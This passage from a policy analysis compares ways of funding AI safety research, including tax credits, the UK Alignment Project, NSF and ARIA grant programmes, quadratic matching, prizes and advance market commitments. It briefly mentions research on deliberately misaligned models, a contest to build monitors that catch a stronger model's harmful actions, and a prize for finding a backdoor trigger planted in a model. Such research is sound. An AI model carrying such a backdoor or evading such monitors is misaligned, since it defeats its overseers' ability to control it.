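The American proposal's broad definition of safety would make the problem worse. RLHF would presumably count as alignment, and much work on privacy, fairness and collaboration between people and AI is ordinary product development. A narrower list could favour research that companies have little other reason to do, such as building small misaligned models to study, which Guest and colleagues suggest. It would exclude some valuable work but make it harder for companies to relabel ordinary work as safety research.

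Haykel expects publication to let outsiders judge whether the credit is producing meaningful research. Papers can show what a company studied, but they are a poor guide to what the work cost, and the credit depends on that cost. A company could publish a modest paper and claim an expensive training run as part of its cost. An auditor would need records of staff time and computing use for each project, ideally for projects the company registered as safety research before starting them. According to a summary of the draft *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2025), the IRS would require detailed documentation, draw on its experience with ordinary research claims, and use industry benchmarks. Of these, benchmarks would help least, for the reason Arbel himself gives.

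The publication requirement also affects which research companies claim for. A $10 million project earns a credit of $2.5 million, so a developer will keep the results secret if it would lose more than that if rivals used them. Companies will therefore mostly claim the credit for research whose findings cost them little to share.

The required risk policy is a weaker condition than the safety standard in the previous models, because a company can meet it by writing a document. Haykel notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such policies. The condition would have changed little at those companies unless officials set demanding rules for the policies' contents.

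### Who could claim it

A tax credit is worth most to companies that owe tax, and universities and non-profit research groups generally pay no corporate income tax. Independent teams would be outside the scheme anyway, because Haykel describes it as a credit for developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. A credit would also arrive too late to pay a new group's set-up costs.

Under the ordinary rules, loss-making developers would have to wait to use the credit, which they could carry forward for up to 20 years. At a 10% discount rate, a five-year wait reduces the value of a 25% credit to about 15.5%. Small start-ups can instead use up to $500,000 of the credit a year against payroll taxes, which at a 25% rate is the credit on $2 million of research. Haykel suggests that loss-making developers could receive the credit in cash or sell it to other companies. Either change would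 help them, but large companies would probably still benefit most. In 2013, corporations with revenue of at least $250 million made 14% of claims for the ordinary credit and received 85% of the money.

Outside researchers could benefit indirectly if developers hired them, but under the ordinary credit, companies can generally count only 65% of what they pay for contract research. If a safety credit copied that rule, a dollar spent inside the company would earn 25 cents and a dollar paid to a university about 16 cents, which would encourage developers to keep the work in-house. Counting contracts in full would remove this bias, but developers would still choose the projects, so research that might embarrass them would need a grant from someone else.

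### When suppliers raise their prices

A research credit increases demand for computing power and specialist staff, so part of the subsidy may pass to suppliers and staff through higher prices and salaries. The risk is clearer for Arbel's consumer credit, because the AI provider sets the price that the credit is meant to reduce and could raise it in response.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* includes a subsidy of this kind. A company adapts a developer's model for its own customers and pays a fee for each use, and the government reimburses part of the fee. The company gets better at working with the model over time, so the developer may charge a low fee at first to win its future business. A subsidy increases use of the model and can make it more profitable to charge a high fee from the start.

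In one illustration, the low fee is 0.8, the high fee is 2.5 and the subsidy is 0.5. If the developer switches to the high fee, the business pays 2.0 after the subsidy, compared with 0.8 without it. The developer also shares less of the information that helps the business adapt the model. The business then invests less in adapting it, and customers are worse off even before counting the cost to taxpayers.

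This happens only when the value of experience with one model falls within a certain range. In another range, the subsidy leads the developer to share more information, and the developers, the business and its customers all gain. The size of the price rise also depends on the assumption that the developer can choose between only two fees. With a full range of prices, it might raise its fee by less than the subsidy, a case the paper leaves to later research.

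Arbel's credit differs because only certified providers would qualify. It would work partly by letting them raise their prices somewhat, since the extra revenue repays the cost of becoming safe enough to be certified. Any extra revenue beyond that cost is a windfall. A single certified provider could keep most of the credit, but several competing for the same customers would have to pass more of it on. Capping fees might not be enough, because a provider could still share less information with its customers.

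## Government grants to research teams: the UK Alignment Project and two other programmes

Grants can reach the university groups and new non-profits that a tax credit would leave out. Governments have designed them differently. The UK's Alignment Project supports dozens of separate projects, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave conventional academic grants, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) pays teams to build parts of a single plan.

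### The first round of the Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with about £15 million for research on how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and on how to design systems that won't try to do them. The first backers included public bodies in Britain and Canada, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several others joined later and brought the total to £27 million.

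Researchers first submitted a short proposal, with up to 500 words on the problem they wanted to solve. UK AISI reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It judged them on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver, and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team then had three or four weeks to improve its proposal with help from an expert called a research sponsor. Sponsors could not sit on the final assessment panel, because they might have favoured the teams they had helped.

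On 20 February 2026, DSIT announced awards to 60 projects in eight countries. At most 7.5% of all applications succeeded, compared with 59% of those shortlisted. If all £27 million went to these projects, the average award was £450,000.

The winners work in fields that include mathematics, economics and cognitive science. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system that checks its own hypotheses and has no goals. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what happens when designers can make a system forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. All three projects are exploratory research, which Trout suspects companies undersupply.

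### Newcomers and the missing second round

In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, UK AISI said it wanted ideas from researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". It did not say in its announcement how many of the 60 winning teams were new to safety research. The fund has probably attracted some newcomers, since Bergemann and Morris are known for their work in economics, but three examples chosen to show the range of the awards aren't enough to establish the newcomers' share.

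The rules favour people already successful in another field over those starting a research career. Independent researchers can apply, and UK AISI usually pairs them with an organisation that manages the grant. But PhD students cannot lead a project unless their university employs them, and the grant does not cover training. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI told a career changer that approval was less likely without evidence of having delivered work in the field.

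In the entry model, every team that entered was certain to receive a grant. A real applicant with a 7.5% chance of winning £450,000 can expect about £34,000 on average, too little to justify hiring staff in advance. The short first stage reduces this problem because a team can apply before spending much. Grants also cover the salaries of new researchers, and UK AISI allows time for recruitment, so the programme can more easily bring in a professor who has the skills and needs money for staff than a group that must first build up a record.

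A researcher who changes field also needs some prospect of money after the first grant ends. Alignment Project grants should last 6 to 24 months, and UK AISI does not intend them to cover a full four-year PhD. In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer. By August, however, UK AISI had posted a notice on its Alignment Project web page that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. UK AISI had told rejected applicants that they could revise their proposals for future rounds, so the change may have affected several hundred teams.

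It is too early to judge the programme by its results. A project that began when UK AISI announced the awards in February would finish between August 2026 and early 2028. The announcement describes the teams' plans and lists no findings.

### What the money pays for

An Alignment Project grant is close to the lump-sum grant in the entry model, but with more conditions. UK AISI agrees a budget with the team and covers all eligible costs within it, such as staff, software, materials, travel and some overheads. It pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones. If a team cannot finish, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. A team must therefore do the agreed work to collect the full amount, but it earns nothing more for producing additional findings.

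Payment in arrears makes the grant less helpful to teams short of cash. A team that spends an 18-month award of £450,000 evenly would have to cover £25,000 of costs before its first payment arrived. A university can easily do that, but a new non-profit may struggle. UK AISI will consider paying in advance in exceptional cases.

Companies may receive venture capital instead of a grant, in which case private investors in the coalition buy a share of the business. This suits a company that expects to sell its safety tools, but it does little for research that mostly benefits others, because investors earn a return only on what the company can charge for. A British subsidy rule caps some grants to businesses at £315,000 over three years.

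### Computing power and mentoring

The Alignment Project also offers teams credits for computing power, mainly from AWS, which allow experiments that most university groups could not afford. Credits are less flexible than cash. Suppose a team would spend £120,000 of a £400,000 cash grant on computing. Giving it £300,000 in cash and £100,000 in credits instead makes no difference, because it can still buy everything it wanted. If it would have spent only £40,000 on computing, the other £60,000 of credits will go to extra experiments, even if the team would rather have hired another researcher.

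Credits may still be good value for the fund. Donating spare capacity costs a cloud company less than customers normally pay for it, so the credits may be worth more to researchers than they cost the donor. They most help teams that have experiments in mind and lack only the computing power, and are of little use to a mathematician working on a proof.

As a further benefit in kind, researchers from UK AISI's alignment team can mentor a project from start to finish, typically in monthly calls. This should help newcomers most, since they may not know which problems are open or what others have already tried. It could also reduce the duplicated work that makes extra teams less valuable in the entry model. But advice from a single institute may lead 60 teams towards the same view of the field, although they were funded partly to provide different views.

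Mentoring also takes researchers away from their own work. If each project needed two days of a researcher's time a month, 60 projects would occupy about six people full time. An assessment of the programme should count this time as well as the £27 million.

### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI's £5.6 million is roughly a fifth of the fund and would pay for about 12 projects of average cost. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection process and would only increase the number of vetted projects the fund could support. It hopes independent teams will explore ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working.

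The timing supports OpenAI's claim about selection, since UK AISI planned to make its funding decisions by 19 November 2025 and OpenAI announced its contribution in February 2026. But the claim doesn't cover the other funders. UK AISI told applicants in its guidance that each funder in the coalition could score applications by its own criteria and that final decisions would take these reviews into account. It did not say which funders would do this. Anthropic and AWS had been members since the launch, and OpenAI or Microsoft could ask to score applications in a later round.

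A company could also influence the fund without scoring any projects. Officials who hope for another contribution have a reason to avoid funding projects that might embarrass the donor, such as a study of dangerous behaviour in its latest model. There is no public evidence that this has happened. UK AISI could make such influence easier to detect by publishing which funder paid for each project and which funders scored it.

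Conflicts of interest can also arise without company money. Bengio founded LawZero, which won a grant, and he sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. UK AISI says it considers conflicts of interest throughout the assessment, but its guidance for applicants does not state whether the advisory board helps choose projects.

NSF separated donors from funding decisions more clearly in its own programme. Its partners were Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, and Good Ventures, a related foundation. Both could observe the review process and read the reviews without the reviewers' names, but NSF alone chose the winners. It also barred the partners' employees from taking part in any proposal. The partners still helped shape the programme before anyone applied, since NSF announced it after a year of negotiation, according to the forum post *$20 Million in NSF Grants for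 Safety Research*.

### Conventional academic grants from NSF

NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on about nine awards a year, according to its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Five smaller and four larger awards at these maximums would use the full budget of $10 million a year. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million, equal to a quarter of the planned total.

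Only American universities and non-profit research organisations could apply to the NSF programme, so it could not support start-ups or foreign teams. However, its grants lasted long enough to pay for most or all of a PhD, which made them better suited than Alignment Project grants to training new researchers. NSF also held annual meetings to build a community among the teams it supported.

NSF tried to exclude ordinary AI research that had been relabelled as safety work. It would not fund a project that made a system safer mainly by improving its performance, such as its accuracy, on standard tasks. A tax credit would face the same relabelling problem, and tax officials are less able than expert reviewers to apply such a rule. NSF also excluded research on protecting systems from attackers, which many people count as part of AI safety.

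NSF later announced $10.9 million for eleven projects, about $1 million each. Several concern robots, self-driving cars or power grids, and only two of the project descriptions clearly focus on systems that generate text or other content. A Harvard team, for example, is seeking mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. Most of the programme was therefore only loosely related to the problems that worry the Alignment Project's funders, although methods for detecting unfamiliar situations could be useful to both programmes.

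NSF fixed the size of each grant in advance. Researchers had to file a report every year, and a late report could delay further payments and new applications. These rules did not require the research to succeed, so a team whose ideas failed would keep its grant if it explained what it had done.

It should be possible to trace the programme's papers through NSF's records, because every proposal's title began with "SLES" and researchers had to acknowledge their grant number in publications. But a count of those papers could overstate the programme's effect, since academics often combine several sources of funding and might have written similar papers without the NSF grant.

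The programme's two deadlines were in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF now lists it as archived. NSF has since joined DARPA in running AI Forge, whose awards are similar in size but last only a year.

### ARIA's single plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million, more than twice that of the Alignment Project. It began in mid-2024 and will end in 2027. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do useful work, such as helping to run an electricity grid, under a mathematical guarantee of safety. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act only after checking a proof that its actions met agreed safety requirements.

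ARIA divided this plan among teams with different jobs. Some developed a mathematical language for describing real systems and safety requirements, and others would turn that language into software. A machine learning team would train AI to use the software, and a final group would test it in industry. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists at least 18 theory teams, 11 active and 7 closed. They include university groups in Britain, Italy and Estonia, a non-profit and two independent researchers.

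With separate grants, each team decides for itself what other teams need. Under a common plan, ARIA can prevent two teams from doing the same work and make sure that one team's software works with another's theory. The disadvantage is that a mistaken assumption in the plan affects every team. ARIA's teams would all lose something if its mathematical language proved unworkable, whereas a bad idea in one of the Alignment Project's 60 projects doesn't stop the other 59.

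ARIA has already had to change its plan to give £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to a single non-profit for the machine learning work. According to its funding call (ARIA, 2025), up to five teams had received money to spend three and a half months preparing bids, and the winner would have worked from early 2026 until the end of 2027. The agency stopped the competition close to the deadline of 1 October 2025.

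David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, gave his reasons in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Commercial models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably choose none of the bidders. When a colleague suggested ending the competition immediately, he agreed.

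ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. It also dropped another part of the original case for the programme, because it no longer expected countries to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only through a gatekeeper. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, as its current director, Nora Ammann, explained in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026. The first application is cybersecurity, where teams use AI to write software with proofs that it has certain security properties.

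For this work, ARIA reviews applications every quarter and accepts bids from companies, universities and non-profits. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate "red team" attacks the software they produce, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA can therefore see fairly quickly whether a team is making progress. Such tests would be much harder to design for the exploratory theory that the Alignment Project supports, because it may take years to find out whether an idea works.

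The change of course also made the programme less central to AI safety research. A verified firewall protects a power station from attackers who use AI, but it does not make the AI any less likely to help them. Dalrymple expects the tools to be useful to the leading AI companies, which could use them to train models that are better at formal reasoning. He sees this as good for everyone, because such models would also make the tools more valuable. But it is still a spillover into capability research, which a funder following the advice of Guest and colleagues would have to weigh against the gain in safety.

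### How the three designs compare

| | Alignment Project | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | UK AISI and partners | NSF and two foundations | ARIA |
| Budget | £27m | $20m planned | £59m |
| What is fixed | Each project's budget | Each project's budget | The programme's budget and end date |
| What depends on progress | Monthly payments, after milestone reports | Little, if the team files its reports | Which parts of the plan continue |
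| Who can apply | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country | American universities and research non-profits | Universities, non-profits and companies |
| Length of support | 6 to 24 months | Up to 3 or 4 years | Until the end of 2027 at the latest |

None of the programmes pays more for each additional unit of research, so they should mainly affect how many researchers enter the field. Offering stable funding limits a funder's freedom to change direction. NSF's longer grants give researchers more reason to move into the field, but they would have committed the agency for up to four years even if commercial progress had overtaken the work. ARIA avoided that commitment, but this hurt teams that had prepared to bid.

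### What the record shows about additionality

No one appears to have evaluated any of the three programmes by comparing supported teams with similar unsupported ones. Each Alignment Project team must submit a final report, which UK AISI will check against the agreed outcomes. That check can show whether a team did what it promised, but not whether it would have done the same work with funding from elsewhere.

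The 800 applications show strong demand for funding. They are weaker evidence that researchers had no other way to pay for their projects, because a short first proposal takes little effort to write. UK AISI asked applicants to explain why they needed its support, but need was not among its five criteria for choosing projects. For its smaller AISI Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000, UK AISI did ask for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", although officials can rarely check whether a project meets that condition.

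The amount of extra safety research the grants produce probably varies a good deal among the 60 projects. LawZero was set up to work on safe AI, so its grant adds only the work it could not have done with its other resources. The economists and physicists had plenty of other subjects to study, and without the grants they might have spent less time on AI safety, or none. But their safety research replaces research in economics or physics that also had some value, so the gain to society is the difference in value between the two.

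The same reasoning applies to NSF's grants. A robotics group that already studied reliable control systems may have changed its emphasis only slightly to fit the programme. The published project summaries don't show how large the change was.

ARIA's cancelled competition is the most informative case because the agency decided that spending the planned £18 million would add little. ARIA says its programmes should pursue things that are unlikely to happen without it, and Dalrymple applied that test again after circumstances had changed. But his decision relied on a forecast, and AI companies may have improved their models' general abilities without producing everything that ARIA's gatekeeper would have needed.

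### An evaluation that would work

UK AISI could learn more about the effect of its grants from the applications it already holds. Economists have evaluated grants in other sciences by comparing applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. The two groups should be similar in quality, so a large difference in what they do afterwards is probably due to the grant. For the Alignment Project, UK AISI could compare the 20 lowest-scoring winners with the 20 shortlisted teams that came closest to winning.

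Evaluators would learn most by checking whether the rejected teams carried out their projects anyway. Suppose that after two years 18 of the 20 winners had completed their projects, and 8 of the 20 rejected teams had completed theirs with other money. The grants would have raised the completion rate from 40% to 90%, so every two grants would have produced one additional project. At an average of £450,000 per grant, each additional project would have cost £900,000.

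UK AISI should also ask how much time each team spent on safety research and whether its new staff came from other safety groups. Experts who did not know which teams won grants could judge the quality of the results, since counting papers would give a minor result the same weight as an important one.

The method requires a clear record of how UK AISI made its decisions. If several funders scored the same proposals by different criteria, there may be no single funding line, and some projects may have won with lower scores than others that lost. The comparison would still be possible if a team's chance of winning rose sharply at some score, but the estimate would be less precise.

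The £12 million that arrived later might allow another comparison. The original £15 million would have paid for about 33 average projects. If UK AISI funded projects in order of score, the other 27 received grants only because of the later money. Their results would indicate what the extra money bought, which would help a government decide whether to expand a programme.

With only 20 teams in each group, chance could have a large effect on the result. In the example, the true increase in the completion rate could plausibly be from 25 to 75 percentage points, which would put the cost of an additional project between £600,000 and £1.8 million. Three rounds of the same size would narrow the cost range to about £700,000 to £1.3 million. Cancelling the second round therefore also makes the programme harder to evaluate.

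In a future round, UK AISI could use a partial lottery. With 101 shortlisted proposals and money for 60, the panel could fund the best 40, reject the weakest 21 and draw 20 winners at random from the 40 in between. Chance alone would then separate the funded proposals from the unfunded ones in the middle group. The panel would lose little, because reviewers can rarely be confident that the 60th proposal is better than the 61st.

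Both methods measure the effect of grants on projects near the funding line. The strongest proposals may find other funders more easily, so the grants could make less difference to whether they go ahead. The comparison would also leave out most of the benefit of the sponsors' early advice, because all 101 shortlisted teams received it. To measure that benefit, UK AISI would have to follow the teams that narrowly missed the shortlist.

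NSF could use the same approach with its reviewers' ratings, but about 20 awards over two years are too few for a reliable result unless it combined them with awards from similar programmes. ARIA has no comparable cutoff between funded and rejected applicants, because its teams do different jobs. It could instead list the abilities that the cancelled £18 million was meant to produce and check at the end of 2027 whether commercial models have them.

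## Matching developers' contributions and paying prizes for results

In the grant programmes above, officials and their expert reviewers decide which projects to fund before anyone has done the work. A government could leave more of that choice to AI developers by matching their contributions to shared research. It could also offer a prize for a result and pay once someone produces it.

### How quadratic funding works

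*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes matching as part of a compulsory government scheme for disasters too large for private insurers. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on how risky an expert panel thought it was. Part of the revenue would go to safety research. Developers and research institutions would propose projects, and each developer would contribute to whichever it liked.

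The government would then top up each project by a rule called quadratic funding, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, devised for public goods in general:

total funding = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

Here *c*₁ is the first developer's contribution, *c*₂ the second's, and so on. If four developers give £1 million each, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = £16 million, of which £12 million is public money. If one developer gives £4 million, the project receives £4 million and the government adds nothing.

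| How developers contribute £4m | Total funding | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| One gives £4m | £4m | £0 |
| Two give £2m each | £8m | £4m |
| One gives £3.7m and three give £0.1m each | £8.2m | £4.2m |
| Four give £1m each | £16m | £12m |

Research that only one developer will pay for probably benefits mainly that developer, which can fund it alone. Research that many developers value is more likely to go unfunded, because each hopes the others will pay. The formula offsets this incentive to hold back. With four equal contributors, an extra £1 from one of them raises the project's funding by about £4, so a developer that receives a quarter of the benefit has reason to give as if it received the whole benefit.

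Suppose a project with funding of *F* million pounds is worth 2√*F* million to each of four developers. Without matching, they contribute only £1 million between them, because beyond that point another pound is worth less than a pound to any one developer. With matching, each gives £1 million and the project receives £16 million. Another pound would then be worth 25p to each developer and exactly £1 to the four together, so £16 million is the best amount for them as a group. Buterin and colleagues prove that the formula produces the best amount for the group in general, provided that contributors act independently and ignore the cost of the public top-up.

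The formula counts only the benefits to those who contribute. If the public gained as much from the research as the four developers combined, the best budget would be £64 million. Trout relies on the fee to account for the public's benefit. If the fee reflects the harm that a disaster would do to everyone, research that lowers the risk also saves developers money, and they will contribute accordingly. Without such a fee, matching would direct public money towards whatever research the industry finds useful.

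Trout expects projects to need little vetting, because the government would choose which risks the expert survey covers and developers would want to reduce those risks. But the formula would top up shared capability research just as much, so officials would still have to check that each project was about safety.

### Split identities and collusion

The formula assumes that every contributor is a separate organisation. A developer that passed £4 million through four subsidiaries could collect the £12 million top-up by itself. A programme that pays only a tenth of the full match is still vulnerable. Buterin and colleagues give the example of a person who poses as 20 people and doubles her money. Leading AI developers are easier to identify than anonymous donors, and Trout's scheme would have to register them anyway. It would be harder to decide whether to count a start-up and the large company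 that owns part of it as one contributor or two.

Developers could also collude. Suppose four of them each plan to spend £4 million on a project that is useless to the other three. If each pays for its own project, none receives a top-up. If each spreads its £4 million equally across all four projects, every project receives £16 million, and the government pays a total of £48 million for projects that each benefit only one developer.

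Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, found signs of collusion on Gitcoin, a platform that uses quadratic funding to support open-source software. When members of a project team contributed to other projects, at least 20% of those contributions were reciprocated. Some teams may have liked each other's work, so this does not prove collusion.

Buterin and colleagues argue that large cartels tend to break up. In their example, a programme pays a tenth of the full match, and 100 people each put $1,000 into a sham project and divide the $1 million it receives. Each gains $9,000, but a member who secretly contributes nothing gains $9,801. This protection depends on the match being small. If four developers put £1 million each into a sham project with the full match, each gains £3 million. One that contributed nothing would receive a quarter of £9 million, or £2.25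 million, so it would do better to contribute.

Buterin and colleagues also recommend auditing small groups that attract large sums. In AI, that would mean auditing every project, because only a handful of developers could contribute.

### Capped budgets and few contributors

The top-up grows roughly with the square of the number of contributors. Four developers giving £1 million each require £12 million of public money, but eight require £56 million. Pasquini studied two Gitcoin rounds, which lasted 19 and 16 days. In both, the promised top-ups in the main categories exceeded the available money in less than four days.

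Gitcoin then scales down every top-up to fit the budget, which weakens the incentive to contribute. If the government in the earlier example had £6 million instead of £12 million, each developer would give £750,000 instead of £1 million, and the project would receive £9 million instead of £16 million. In Pasquini's data, too, people gave less when they could expect a smaller match.

A capped budget also makes projects compete for matching money. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) finds that a large, coordinated group can draw it away from projects that smaller groups value. If most developers build their systems in the same way, they could leave little funding for research on an alternative design. Contributors may also find it hard to predict what their money will achieve. According to *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022), some contributions could raise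 a project's funding by less than the amount given.

With few contributors, each developer's decision moves a lot of public money. If a fifth developer added £10,000 to the project with four £1 million contributions, the government would have to add £800,000. If one of the original four withdrew, the project would lose £7 million. A single developer could influence what the researchers study by threatening to withdraw.

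Buterin and colleagues consider letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. A developer could then oppose research with dangerous spillovers. Paying £1 million against the four-developer project, for example, would cut its funding from £16 million to £9 million. But a company could also pay to cut funding for research into faults in its own models.

Developers already pool some money without the formula. Leading developers and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023. It has more than $10 million and chose one group of projects from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A government could match contributions to a fund like this pound for pound and let independent experts choose the projects. It would not learn from developers' own choices of projects, but no developer could direct public money to its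 own project. That seems the safer way to match developers' money because there are so few of them.

### Prizes and advance purchase commitments

Matched contributions can reach a team before it starts work, while a prize pays a fixed sum to a team that has already met a goal. An advance market commitment promises a price for each unit of a future product that meets a specification. Suppose a government wants a device that monitors AI chips. It could offer a prize of $20 million for the first working prototype, or $200 for each of the first 100,000 devices. Both could cost $20 million, but a company that made a single device would receive $20 million from the prize and only $200 from the commitment.

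The best-known commitment paid for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which kills hundreds of thousands of young children a year. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and the vaccine alliance Gavi launched the scheme in 2009. Gavi's *How it works* gives the main terms:

- An independent committee checks that a vaccine meets the specification.
- The manufacturer promises to supply a share of 200 million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose.
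- It receives the same share of the $1.5 billion, paid as an extra $3.50 on about a fifth of its doses.

A company that promises 50 million doses a year can therefore receive $375 million from the fund, and would earn an average of at most $4.25 a dose over the ten years.

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), written by three economists who helped design the scheme, explains the supply promise. An extra $3.50 per dose would use up the fund after about 430 million doses, however quickly a company made them. A sole manufacturer could therefore build a small factory and still eventually collect all the money. Gavi gave manufacturers a reason to build larger factories by tying each company's share of the fund to the capacity it promised.

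### The dispute over the vaccine commitment

Few dispute that the scheme failed to speed up research. Boston Consulting Group evaluated it in *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015) and found very little effect on vaccine development. GSK and Pfizer, the first two suppliers, already had vaccines in late development when the donors chose the disease.

The evidence on supply is better. Fifty-three countries introduced the pneumococcal vaccine within six years, compared with 19 for each of two earlier vaccines. Kremer and colleagues report that pneumococcal coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought without such a commitment, but they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the scheme. By 2015 Gavi had also spent $1.184 billion of its other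 money on the pneumococcal vaccine, more than the $851 million from the fund, so Boston Consulting Group does not credit the commitment alone.

Critics say the donors paid too much. Light (2011), in *Saving the pneumococcal AMC and GAVI*, called the scheme a costly surplus contract for selling new vaccines. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières calculated in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that 82% of the $1.5 billion had gone to Pfizer and GSK. It argued that poor countries had lacked the vaccine because of its price rather than a lack of research.

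Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the two companies would probably have accepted less, since both kept supplying the vaccine when the price fell to $2.90. But they consider paying too little the worse mistake, because children go without vaccines if companies refuse to take part. In one of their calculations, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4% risk that companies would refuse the lower price. The Serum Institute of India agreed in 2020 to supply the vaccine at $2 (Gavi, *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically*, 2020), but its vaccine is cheaper to make, so this doesn't settle whether the other two companies were overpaid.

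Gavi also had to choose between more manufacturers and more vaccine. It held back part of the fund to attract a third company, and Boston Consulting Group found that, as a result, GSK and Pfizer expanded less than they might have. Shortages followed, and some countries had to delay their programmes. The Serum Institute eventually entered, but it had also received grants, and its first award from the fund was only $75 million.

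For AI safety, this is evidence that a purchase commitment can expand the supply of a product that already exists or nearly does. Such a commitment might help spread a proven monitoring tool, but the evidence offers little support for using commitments to pay for exploratory research. Kremer and colleagues still think that commitments for more distant goals could bring larger benefits. They suggest that buyers pay part of the price in these cases, so that donors do not fund a product that meets the specification but is useless. If AI developers had to pay a small part of the price of a safety tool, their purchases would show whether it worked in practice, though not how much it benefited the public.

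### Which safety problems have checkable results

In his 2026 post *ai safety prizes*, Oscar Delaney argues that prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner and judges can easily verify the result. He considers the most promising subject to be compute verification, which means checking what the chips in a data centre are used for, perhaps with a device that lets them run finished AI models but not train new ones. A funder could specify the device's cost and quality, then offer a prize for a prototype or commit to buying a set number of devices.

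The results of research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems can be partly checked. Delaney suggests a contest in which entrants use a weak model to build a supervisor that catches a stronger model's harmful actions. The rules could set a minimum success rate and a maximum amount of computing power.

Some interpretability problems also have clear answers. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding a hidden trigger that Jane Street had planted in a model. The organisers knew the answer, so they could check each entry. But success shows only that a method can find a planted trigger, whereas the faults that most worry safety researchers may arise during training without anyone knowing. Delaney also warns that the field changes quickly, so a prize for a particular approach could be out of date within a year.

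Alignment is much harder to specify, and Delaney has doubts about a technical prize even for narrow parts of the problem. A test that today's models pass might reveal little about more capable ones. Instead, a varied panel of researchers could award a prize, perhaps worth billions of dollars, once they agreed with great confidence that someone had solved the problem. Delaney prefers to reward smaller advances, since he expects progress to come in many steps. Annual prizes for the best papers would do this, but they would take up experts' time, and researchers might write what they thought the judges wanted to read. He also considers policy research a poor subject for prizes, because judging a policy idea can be harder than coming up with one.

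A reader of the post suggested judging work in hindsight. Juries would review each of ten years on ten later occasions, each time awarding $10 million to whoever had done most that year to make things go well, for a total of $1 billion. Nobody would have to specify a solution in advance, and the later juries would know which ideas had lasted. But researchers would find it hard to guess what a jury might value ten years later, and many would wait years for any money.

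### Who can afford to compete

Under a prize scheme, the team bears the early costs and the risk of failure. If a project costs £1 million and has a one-in-five chance of winning, a £5 million prize would cover the cost on average. That might be enough for a large company that can spread its risk over many projects.

A small team needs a much larger prize. Suppose it has £2 million and would only just accept a bet with equal chances of doubling or halving its money. Losing the contest would halve its money, so it would enter only for a prize of at least £31 million. A company with £100 million and the same attitude to risk would enter for about £5.1 million. A team with less than £1 million could not enter without a lender or investor.

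Waiting to pay a prize adds to its cost. Delaney points out that a philanthropist whose investments are growing quickly can benefit by paying later. Another reader replied that this helps only if the funder expects a higher return than the competitors do, because the competitors lose by waiting to be paid. Delaney's argument is weaker still for governments, which mostly fund research from taxes and borrowing.

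Prizes can also make teams less productive. A team that shares an early result or a useful tool may help a rival win, so teams have a reason to keep their work secret, and several may solve the same intermediate problem. Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results, on condition that the winners publish them. These prizes would also give teams some money sooner. He expects cash to motivate independent and academic researchers more than the leading AI companies, so funders could exclude those companies from some prizes.

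Combining a grant with a prize would help small teams enter. If the government paid £800,000 of the £1 million cost in advance, the team with £2 million would enter for a prize of about £1.25 million. The average public cost for that team would be £1.05 million, compared with £6.2 million if the government offered only the £31 million prize. But the grant would also attract teams with little chance of winning, so officials would again have to judge applicants before the work began.

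## What large funding increases did in other sciences

Public funding for AI safety research is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on the field. The evidence is better in medicine and energy, where governments have funded research on a large scale for decades.

### The doubling of the American medical research budget

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government raised the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), its main funder of medical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Adjusted for consumer price inflation, the budget grew 76% in those five years, compared with 40% over the decade to 1997. Growth then slowed to 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and stopped in the next two years. By 2007, inflation had left the budget worth 6.6% less than in 2004.

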